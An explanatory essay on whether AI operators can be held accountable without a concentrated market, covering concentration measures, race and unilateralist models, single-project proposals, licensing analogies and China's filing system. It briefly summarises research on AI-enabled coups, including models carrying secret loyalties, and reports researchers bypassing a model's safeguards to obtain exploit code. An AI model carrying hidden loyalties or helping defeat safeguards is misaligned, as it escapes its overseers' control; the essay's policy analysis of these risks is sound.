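# Keeping AI operators accountable without reducing their number

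## What it takes to hold an AI operator to account, and how operators are counted

An AI operator is any organisation or person that develops an AI model, hosts one, or offers a service built on one. An operator is accountable when an authority can identify it, it has to explain its conduct, and somebody can make it bear the consequences.

All of this looks easier with few operators, because a regulator with forty staff can get to know five companies but not five thousand. Some people therefore suspect that accountability rules need a market of few firms, or that they create one because small firms cannot handle the paperwork. The question is whether a state can identify AI operators and enforce rules on them without a concentrated market. If it cannot, it has to trade accountability against competition.

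### Developers, hosts and service providers

A developer trains a model by running very large calculations over text, images or other data, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it gives useful results. A host runs the trained model on its computers and returns output to whoever submits a request. A service provider offers a product that relies on the model, such as a tutoring app. Training and hosting both require processing power, called compute, which operators usually rent from cloud companies.

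In an invented case, a small clinic wants a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions between appointments. It rents access to a language model from a cloud company, which hosts the model but did not develop it; another company did. The clinic's staff write the standing instructions, load the clinic's leaflets into the system and put the chatbot online under the clinic's name, which makes the clinic the service provider. A patient then asks about a blood thinner, and the chatbot replies with twice the safe dose.

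Who should answer for that depends on where the error came from. If the clinic loaded an outdated leaflet, the fault is largely the clinic's. The clinic also decided to let dosing answers go out without a nurse checking them. If the host swapped the model for a cheaper, compressed version without telling its customers, it should have to explain that. If the developer's own tests showed that the model often fails to follow instructions to refuse dosing questions, the developer should have fixed the problem or warned its customers. The evidence is also spread among the three, since the clinic has the leaflets, the host has the logs showing which version ran, and the developer has the test results.

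The division changes if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. The clinic could then run the model on its own computer and become the host as well as the service provider. The developer might never learn that the clinic exists.

Real supply chains are longer than this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and used an automated search of news articles, press releases and company blogs to trace who supplies models, data, chips, compute and money to whom. From more than 13,000 documents they drew a network of about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appeared. Many fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the company behind a chatbot. Cen and colleagues argue that responsibility fragments when many organisations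 produce a system jointly, and that somebody has to map the links before regulators can tell where to intervene. Their map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals and coverage is densest around the large providers where the search began, so a clinic of the kind just described would probably be missing.

### The parts of accountability

An operator can meet two of the three conditions for accountability and still not be accountable because the third is missing. This is easiest to see in invented cases.

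Identifiability is whether an authority can find out who runs a given AI system and who owns that operator. Ownership is easy to overlook. Imagine a shell company that sells a companion chatbot. Its lawyer fully answers every letter from the regulator, and it keeps enough money in a local bank that a fine hurts and leads it to improve the product. But the regulator cannot discover the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if someone else is named on paper. A court may have barred that person from the business last year, or the person may own four other chatbot companies that look like competitors.

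The duty to explain requires an operator to give its reasons and hand over records of what it tested, changed and knew. Suppose a regulator knows who sells a symptom checker, can see from hospital admissions that the product misses heart attacks, and fines the seller heavily enough that it withdraws the product. If no rule requires the seller to keep logs or disclose them, nobody outside the company learns whether the fault lay in the model, an update or the instructions, and sellers of similar products keep making the same mistake.

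Enforceability is an authority's ability to detect a breach and impose a consequence that changes the operator's behaviour. A large foreign developer might publish long safety reports, answer questions promptly and admit a breach when the regulator finds one, but if the largest fine the law allows is a few minutes of its revenue, it can pay and carry on as before.

### Number of firms and market concentration

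How many operators a market has and how concentrated it is are separate facts. Market concentration is how far a few firms hold most of the market. Its usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), for which one squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large shares count for far more than small ones. A monopolist scores 100², or 10,000, which is the maximum. Five firms with 20% each score 5 × 20² = 2,000. In a market of a thousand firms where one has 70% and the other 999 split the remaining 30% equally, the leader contributes 70² = 4,900 and the others together contribute 999 × (30/999)², which is less than one point. This market is more than twice as concentrated as the five-firm market, although it has two hundred times as many firms.

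Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is five for the five-firm market and about two for the thousand-firm market. In 2023, American antitrust agencies lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800, so both markets would now qualify.

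The calculation requires knowing who owns each firm. If one hidden owner controls all five equal firms, the true score is 10,000, so a state that cannot identify beneficial owners cannot measure concentration properly. A high score also does not prove that a firm has market power, let alone that it abuses it. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers.

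### How concentrated AI markets are

Early forecasts warned that the market for AI models could become extremely concentrated. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a study by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, attributed this risk to the amount of compute and data needed to train an advanced model, and said one or two providers might come to control a significant portion of the whole economy.

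The number of developers has so far risen. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best quality available at a given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and developers typically kept that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", and concedes that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

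Existing estimates differ more than sevenfold, depending on what the analyst counts. Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025. Akimitsu also calculated an index for use from shares on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests from software makers to many rival models. That index was 1,149 in July 2026, with the largest provider at 19%. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lacks data on sales volumes, so it uses proxies for market share. It finds a fall from 4,558 in 2023 to 2,086 in 2026 and treats this as a sign that the market is correcting itself. The fall is encouraging if the proxies are sound, but 2,086 is still above the American line.

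The software company Vercel runs a similar gateway, and its figures show how much measured concentration depends on the measure used. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took 61% of customers' spending but handled 32% of the tokens, the fragments of text in which the industry meters use. Google and DeepSeek each handled more than 22% of tokens. Those shares alone push the concentration index above 2,000 by tokens and above 3,600 by spending.

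| What the analyst counts | Date | HHI | Equal-sized firms with that score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models produced, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 | Akimitsu |
| Proxies for model market share | 2026 | 2,086 | 5 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | over 2,000 | under 5 | calculated from Vercel |
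| Spending on Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | over 3,600 | under 3 | calculated from Vercel |

The disagreement would remain even with better records. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) reviews turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and finds it difficult to get data that both cover the whole market and allow comparison. Gateway data omit everyone who buys directly from a developer or uses a developer's own app. The measures differ most for open-weight models. In August 2026, these models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for 14% of estimated spending; two months earlier the figures were 29% and less than 4% (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines may pay the developer nothing and appear in no gateway's count. Download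 statistics would include that firm, but they do not distinguish a student's experiment from a service with a million users.

Downloads give the starkest picture of a crowded field. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Google, Meta and OpenAI's share of downloads fell sharply, while the shares of unaffiliated developers, community groups and Chinese companies grew. Yet the study also raises the possibility that two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, are starting a new consolidation, which the large number of available models would not necessarily prevent.

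For hosts, the nearest available figures cover cloud infrastructure in general, of which AI is only a part. Akimitsu gives an index of 1,410 for 2025, when the three largest companies held 63%. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67% by the second quarter of 2026. The OECD cites 74% for the top three in 2023. Three firms that share 67% score at least 1,496 however they divide it, and three that share 74% score at least 1,825. Whether the cloud is "highly concentrated" by the American standard therefore depends on the year and on whose figures one uses. Haranas (2026) also reports, in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, so a leading AI developer is now also a large supplier of cloud infrastructure. The supply of AI accelerators, the specialised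 chips on which models run, is more clearly concentrated, with one firm supplying about 86% by the estimate Akimitsu uses.

Evidence on services is thinner. A study by CCIA (2026), a technology trade association with an interest in the answer, reports that startups capture most new revenue from AI applications. That may well be true, but those startups could still depend on few developers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which sorted OpenRouter's 2025 traffic by type of task, found that a small number of commercial providers dominated translation, programming, legal and health-related work. A thousand clinics could each have their own chatbot and still all rent from the same two or three developers.

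Geography also makes enforcement harder. Akimitsu calculates from provisional 2026 figures that the index for frontier models is near 500 when counted by developer but about 5,500 when counted by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. A regulator in any other country has to deal with many developers, few of which are within its borders.

All of this could change. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, expected the industry to become less competitive because the large technology companies control compute, data, models and distribution channels. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the market's structure unsettled and describes four possible futures. All four carry a risk of excessive concentration, but in different layers. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all of them, which matters for any scheme that would make these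 suppliers the gatekeepers of AI.

### The instruments

A licence is permission that an operator must obtain before starting and that the authority can withdraw. Under a general authorisation, anyone may operate after notifying the authority, subject to standard conditions. An operator registry is an official list of operators, their contact details and sometimes their owners. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a supplier, here a seller of compute, to verify its customers' identities and report certain customers. In federated deployment, many independent hosts run the same model or service under common rules. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm.

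Lawmakers can combine these and add tiering, which means lighter duties for smaller or less risky operators. Some recent American laws and bills impose duties only on "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Liability and competition law can provide some accountability without any licence or register.

The number of firms is a poor guide to how such rules affect a market. If half of the 999 small firms in the earlier example closed because of compliance costs and the other half took over their customers, the index would rise by only about one point. Concentration can also rise sharply while the number of firms stays the same, which is harder to notice. Suppose that a hundred service providers each hold 1% of the market, giving an index of 100, and that a new licensing law admits all of them. If hospitals and banks then favour the two best-known licence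 holders, so that those two hold 40% each and the other 98 share the rest, the index rises to about 3,200.

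## The case for having few operators

A small number of operators is cheaper to supervise, because a small regulator can get to know each of them. But a larger budget would make up much of the difference, so cost alone does not show that accountability requires having few operators.

The claim that accountability requires having few operators rests on irreversible harms. Suppose a developer publishes the parameters of a model that turns out to give competent help with making a pathogen, and copies spread within hours. The developer may be easy to find and willing to explain itself, but no fine will retrieve the copies. An authority therefore has to prevent such releases rather than punish them, and it has to succeed with every developer capable of one.

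### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want the common good. Any one of them can take a certain step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, most will hold back, but one agent who overestimates its value is enough for it to happen, and a larger group is more likely to contain such an agent. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

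If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one agent does not act, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that none of them do. In the main example of Bostrom and colleagues, the harm is as large as the typical error in the agents' estimates, so each agent has a 16% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

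Suppose, for illustration, that each AI operator has a 1% chance per year of committing some grave act, whether through carelessness or malice. With 5 operators, the chance of at least one such act in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 100 operators, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 100 operators to be as safe as 5, each one's yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.05%, a twentyfold reduction.

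The argument depends largely on whether the 1% risk comes from each operator or from each thing an operator does. If 100 small developers merge into 5 large ones, each of the 5 may release twenty times as many models. If every release carries its own risk, the total risk stays the same. Merging then helps only if large developers do something that small ones do badly or not at all, such as keeping a competent security team. The argument is also weak for ordinary harms. The number of patients who get a wrong dose from a chatbot depends on how many patients ask and how good the chatbots are, and hardly at all on whether 5 clinics or 100 run them.

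Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, by sharing information, discounting their own optimism or deferring to a group decision. They do not recommend reducing the number of agents. To show how far an agent should discount, they calculate that, under one set of assumptions, a lone agent should act if it estimates the value of the step at above zero, but each of two agents should require an estimate of 0.54, and each of four an estimate of 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent.

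Group decisions matter more for regulation, because an authority cannot count on developers to be this thoughtful. If 100 developers need the same body's approval before they release a dangerous model, that body can still make a mistake, but there are no longer 100 separate chances to make one, even though there are still 100 developers. However, as the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to catch one that skips the approval.

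Having fewer unilateral acts is not always better. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that under their principle, Galileo should apparently have stopped promoting his astronomy and Daniel Ellsberg should have kept the Pentagon Papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their concession that history does not clearly support them. Ellsberg's case bears directly on accountability, since a leak by an insider may be the only way an authority can learn of a breach.

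### Operators that copy one another

The formula assumes that operators fail independently, but AI operators often do not, because they hire from the same pool of people, use similar training methods and rent the same models. In the extreme case, 100 operators run one model with identical safeguards, so either all of them fail or none does. The yearly chance of at least one failure then drops from 63% to 1%. The average number of failures is still one a year, but all 100 operators fail at once, on average one year in a hundred.

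Whether operators should share one model depends on the harm. If a single leak of a pathogen recipe is a catastrophe, further leaks add little, and it is much safer for operators to share one well-tested model. If the operators are hospitals that use the model to sort emergency patients, 100 simultaneous failures are far worse than 100 scattered ones, because no hospital can send its patients to another.

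Critics of concentration are concerned with the second kind of harm. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* points out that when thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. A job applicant whom the model wrongly rejects may face the same rejection from every employer that uses it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, also count this systemic risk among the harms of concentration. The risk depends on the number of models in use. If a thousand clinics all rent from one developer, there are still a thousand operators to supervise, and they are as exposed to shared failures as a monopoly would be.

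### Races between developers

The calculation so far treats each operator's risk as fixed, but competition may raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can compensate by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

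The effect of extra teams is easiest to follow when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. In return it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

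or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged and lowers the expected cost, because each team will probably lose anyway and never have to live with its own shortcuts.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows only its own capability or knows every team's. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest, while skill counts for much more when μ is 6.

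| What each team knows | μ = 1, 2 teams | μ = 1, 5 teams | μ = 6, 2 teams | μ = 6, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as a special case and advise encouraging teams to merge.

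In the model, the danger is also lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is a problem for proposals that developers explain themselves in public, but a developer can show its test results to a regulator without showing them to rivals. The model does not include a regulator. An authority that could enforce a high minimum for s would remove most of the danger whatever the number of teams, so the model supports having few teams mainly where such enforcement fails.

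It also assumes one finishing line and one winner. The OECD found that developers typically hold the lead on quality at a given price for only a few months, which suggests that the market has not worked like that so far, although a sufficiently powerful system could change this. Competition can also improve safety. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, mentions that rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. However, Vipra and Korinek argue that a producer without close competitors has less reason to rush a product out and can more easily take its risks into account.

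### Proposals for a single project

Several writers would end the race to develop advanced AI by allowing only one developer. These plans usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a body that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Member states would ban all other training runs above a set size and make cloud companies block them. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold for a frontier developer in recent American laws. Hausenloy and colleagues consider inspections after training inadequate because a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training. They concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They also mention a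 looser version with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would in effect cap the number of frontier developers.

*Taking control* (2023) calls the same body "the world's only artificial general intelligence project" and adds a global cap on computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It argues that a single training cluster with several decision-makers "would likely be safer and less prone to misuse".

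Others want one country to centralise AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an official American commission on relations with China, which in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a project might not have to nationalise any companies, since it could use so much of the available compute that private companies could no longer train frontier models. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) does call for nationalisation, arguing that AI "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, arguing that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for central management and that governments should resist the current ones.

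The most concrete plan is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. Nine founding countries would contract one or more companies to build AGI. The draft treaty bars members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approves. Each founder would have access to switches that shut down the data centres and would hold part of the encrypted model. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds. The note's author values even a short monopoly because it would give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. He has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

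A monopoly of this kind also needs an end date, or at least a way of setting one. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, among others, and found that none states the conditions under which it will have served its purpose and lapse. Finke proposes a fixed period for a new organisation to work out when limits on AI development can be relaxed. Countries that haven't signed may not wait that long. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so a country that obtained the chips could quickly catch up with the signatories.

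### Who can restrain a single project

A single project would solve identifiability, since everyone would know who had built the most advanced AI, but rules would be harder to enforce against it. A government can fine or close one of five developers and still have four. It may not dare to close the only developer, which may also be strong enough to resist.

In a 2024 note, Forethought judged that centralising Western AI development in a single project would be "probably net bad" because the project would have no competitors to check it, though it stressed how uncertain this judgement was. Competitors have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it. The project's founders could build in checks and balances, but these would depend on policy and be easier to reverse than competition. The gain in security is also doubtful, because a single project would have fewer systems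 to defend but more worth stealing. The race with China might not slow down either, since China might respond by centralising its own work.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how control of advanced AI could let a few people seize a state. Coups have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Leaders could avoid that risk by replacing these people with AI systems built to obey the leaders. Someone at an AI developer could also build a secret loyalty into its models that persists after the army or the civil service adopts them. Or a small group could keep the AI systems that are best at planning and hacking to itself, leaving everyone else without comparable systems to resist with.

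All three routes are easier if there is only one project. With several, engineers at another company can examine a suspect model, and defenders can use systems of similar ability. But most of this protection comes from the first few rivals. Going from one developer to five adds four independent groups that could detect a hidden loyalty. Going from five to a hundred adds much less protection, especially if the other 95 are far behind. By the earlier calculation, it could also raise the yearly risk of a grave act from 5% to 63%. The risk of coups is therefore a strong argument against a monopoly but a weak one against a market with a handful of frontier developers. *AI centralization and the one ring*, which describes the dangers of a single project, also acknowledges that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

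### AT&T's bargain

For decades, the United States allowed a telephone monopoly in return for public duties. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies started competing with AT&T, which had grown out of those patents. By 1907 the country had about six million telephones, up from fewer than 300,000, and the independents ran nearly half. But rival networks often did not connect, so a shop might need two telephones to reach all its customers. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, argued for a single system that would offer "universal service" and accept public regulation.

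In the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913, made under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T promised the government that it would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and stop taking over competitors. But in 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the federal regulator approved them, and AT&T resumed buying competitors. It eventually served about four-fifths of American telephones, and state and federal regulators supervised its prices.

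The United States got a reliable telephone network, and regulators always knew which company to deal with. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 35% in 1920 to 90% in 1970, and AT&T's profits paid for Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. It is unclear how much of this required a monopoly. Telephones had spread very quickly in the years when companies competed, and as incomes rose after 1945, people would have bought many more under any arrangement.

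AT&T's monopoly mostly hurt people who wanted to do something the company had not thought of or did not like. For years AT&T fought the sale of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not listen. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sided with AT&T in 1955, and a court overruled it the next year. The FCC did not give customers a general right to attach other firms' equipment until 1968. The government sued in 1974 to break up the company, and the breakup took effect ten years later.

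Regulators also had no company of similar size against which to check AT&T's claims about its costs. They allowed it to charge enough to cover those costs and earn a fair return, but most of the evidence about them came from AT&T, which bought much of its equipment from its own subsidiary. The break-up in 1984 created seven regional companies that regulators could compare with one another. In 1999, the FCC counted the loss of a comparison among the harms of a proposed merger between two of them, SBC and Ameritech, though it approved the merger with conditions.

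Vipra and Korinek suggest that governments may have to regulate the producers of the most advanced models like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality, safety and access. They also warn that concentration makes it easier for firms to capture their regulators. An AI regulator would have the FCC's problem, but worse, because it understands the technology less well than the developer. It can hardly dispute a sole developer's claim that a safeguard will take a year to build, but if there are five developers and one has built it in a month, the regulator can ask the other four why they have not.

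## The case for licensing every operator that qualifies

An open licensing system would give one authority the power to approve dangerous releases without limiting the number of developers. It would license every applicant that meets its conditions, however many apply.

### Open and limited licences

In an open system, the authority publishes its criteria, so an operator can tell in advance whether it qualifies. The authority must decide by a deadline and give reasons if it refuses, and the applicant can challenge a refusal in court. There is no quota, so the authority cannot use the number of existing operators as a reason to refuse a licence. The licence carries continuing conditions, such as keeping logs, admitting inspectors and reporting changes of ownership. If an operator breaks them, the authority can suspend the licence until the operator fixes the problem, or withdraw it permanently.

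A limited licence can carry the same conditions, but the state also fixes how many licences exist. New York City capped its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 one could cost more than a million dollars. Even a careful driver had to buy or rent a licence from an existing owner, and the owners, many of them deep in debt for their licences, had a strong reason to oppose an increase. A cap makes sense for radio stations because they interfere with each other when too many share a frequency. AI operators do not interfere with each other in this way, so a cap on them would need another justification, such as the risk of irreversible harm.

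Even if every qualified operator is entitled to a licence, a slow authority can limit their number. Suppose it can assess 200 applications a year and receives 250. The backlog grows by 50 a year, and after four years a new applicant has to wait a year before anyone looks at its file. European Union law on services usually treats an application as approved if the authority misses its deadline. That would be reasonable for a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but reckless for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. For such a model, the applicant could instead have the right to ask a court to order a decision.

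Advocates of open licensing can claim that it supplies all three parts of accountability. An applicant that hides its beneficial owner gets no licence. The applicant must also show that its system is safe enough, so the authority does not have to prove that the system is dangerous. Finally, losing the right to sell its product matters even to a company that could easily absorb a fine. The threat of revoking a licence is more believable when customers can switch to other licence holders.

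### Bank charters

A banking licence is issued to the organisation. In the European Union, a new bank normally needs at least €5 million of its own capital and at least two directors with a good reputation and enough experience. It must disclose who holds 10% or more of it, and the supervisor can refuse the licence if those owners are unsuitable. The supervisor must decide within six months of receiving a complete application, and no later than a year after the bank first applies. The law forbids governments from considering whether the market needs another bank. After the bank opens, supervisors inspect it, require more capital as it takes more risk, and can remove its managers or withdraw the licence.

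Banking also shows what can go wrong when entry is open but supervision is weak. In the early nineteenth century, an American bank usually needed its own act of the state legislature, which favoured founders with political friends. In 1837 Michigan let any group open a bank if it met certain conditions, including holding gold and silver coin, which inspectors visited to count. Dozens of banks opened, and within about two years nearly all had failed. Some had sent the same coins from bank to bank ahead of the inspectors. New York passed a similar law in 1838 but made banks deposit bonds with the state to back their notes. Its system lasted, and Congress drew on it for the national bank charter in the 1860s. An AI authority has a similar choice between relying on an operator's account of its safety tests and running the tests itself.

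Few new banks have opened in the United States since the 2008 financial crisis. The country still has more than 4,000 insured banks, but the four largest hold more than a third of the industry's assets.

### Generic medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine together with the factories that make it. Under a 1984 law, any company can apply to sell a generic copy once patents and other exclusive rights no longer block it. The company must show that its copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that about as much of the drug reaches the blood, about as quickly. It does not have to repeat the original clinical trials. For the usual measures of absorption, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original must lie between 80% and 125%. The application also names the factories, which the FDA can inspect.

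Any number of companies can get approval for the same drug, and buyers benefit when many do. The FDA calculated in 2019 that a generic's price was 39% below the original drug's when one company made the generic, and more than 95% below when six or more did.

The system has at times been too slow to deliver this. In October 2012, more than 2,800 applications for generic drugs were waiting. Congress had just allowed the FDA to charge the industry about $300 million a year in fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and the target for a standard application is now ten months. The harm from delay became obvious in 2015, when Turing Pharmaceuticals raised the price of Daraprim, a decades-old treatment for a parasitic infection, from $13.50 to $750 a tablet. Any company could have applied to make a copy, but none had an approved one, and Turing controlled distribution so tightly that competitors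 struggled to get the samples they needed to compare with their own versions. The FDA did not approve the first generic until 2020.

An AI authority could borrow this design for open-weight models. The developer would put a model through full testing once. Each host would then file a short application showing that its copy behaves like the original and has the same safeguards. Hundreds of hosts could qualify. The host in the earlier clinic example, which quietly swapped in a cheaper, compressed version, would have to prove that version was equivalent or stop using it.

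Equivalence is much harder to establish for a language model than for a pill. If a copy answers 10,000 randomly chosen test questions without a serious error, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day could still make 300 serious errors daily. The estimate holds only if patients ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. AI companies also change their products far more often than drug makers do, so a licence would have to specify which changes need a new approval.

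### China's filing system

China has the largest licensing system for AI, although it calls the procedure "filing". Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to file if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots, but a company that uses a model only internally is exempt. Filing amounts to licensing because the company must pass a security assessment and may not launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

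A technical standard from 2024 sets out what the company should test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from incitement to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The company also checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand. The internet regulator's provincial office examines the results first, followed by its national office.

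A service that just calls a filed model needs only a lighter registration with the provincial office. A Chinese version of the clinic could take this route instead of testing someone else's model from scratch. Services already online should display the name of the model they use and its filing number, or the number issued for the service itself, in a prominent place or on the product page. A patient who gets a dangerous answer can then see which model produced it.

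The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, 748 at the end of 2025 and 988 in June 2026. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 filed and 955 registered services by 31 October. Growth has accelerated, since there were 133 new filings and 224 registrations in September and October, while Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* gives 48 and 46 for January and February 2026.

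These figures show that a state can license more than a handful of AI services. They are weaker evidence of competition, because one company can file several services, and most users could still be on two or three of them. They also don't show how hard it is to qualify, because the notice doesn't include the number of refusals or of companies that gave up. Evasion is also hard to estimate. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first stage of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, over six times the number of filed and registered services combined, but it is unclear how many of those products were unlicensed rather than in breach of other rules.

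The greater problem is that the Chinese authorities use the system for censorship. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes how political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of the country's AI systems. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that registration has become a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may tell them. An authority that checks whether a model gives instructions for making pathogens can use the same procedure to check whether it criticises the government. Courts and published criteria can make this harder, but the criteria can themselves require censorship, as they do in China.

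### The American order of June 2026

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, yet in June 2026 its government briefly took two of them off the market. On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

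A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected organisations that defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required an export licence before any foreigner could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

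The concern was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but the government published no assessment to compare with its account. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, later defended the letter in Congress. S&P Global quotes him as saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

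The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised companies that using software over the internet did not count as an export. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether the government had tested other models by the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. An operator in an open licensing system would know the answers to such questions before applying.

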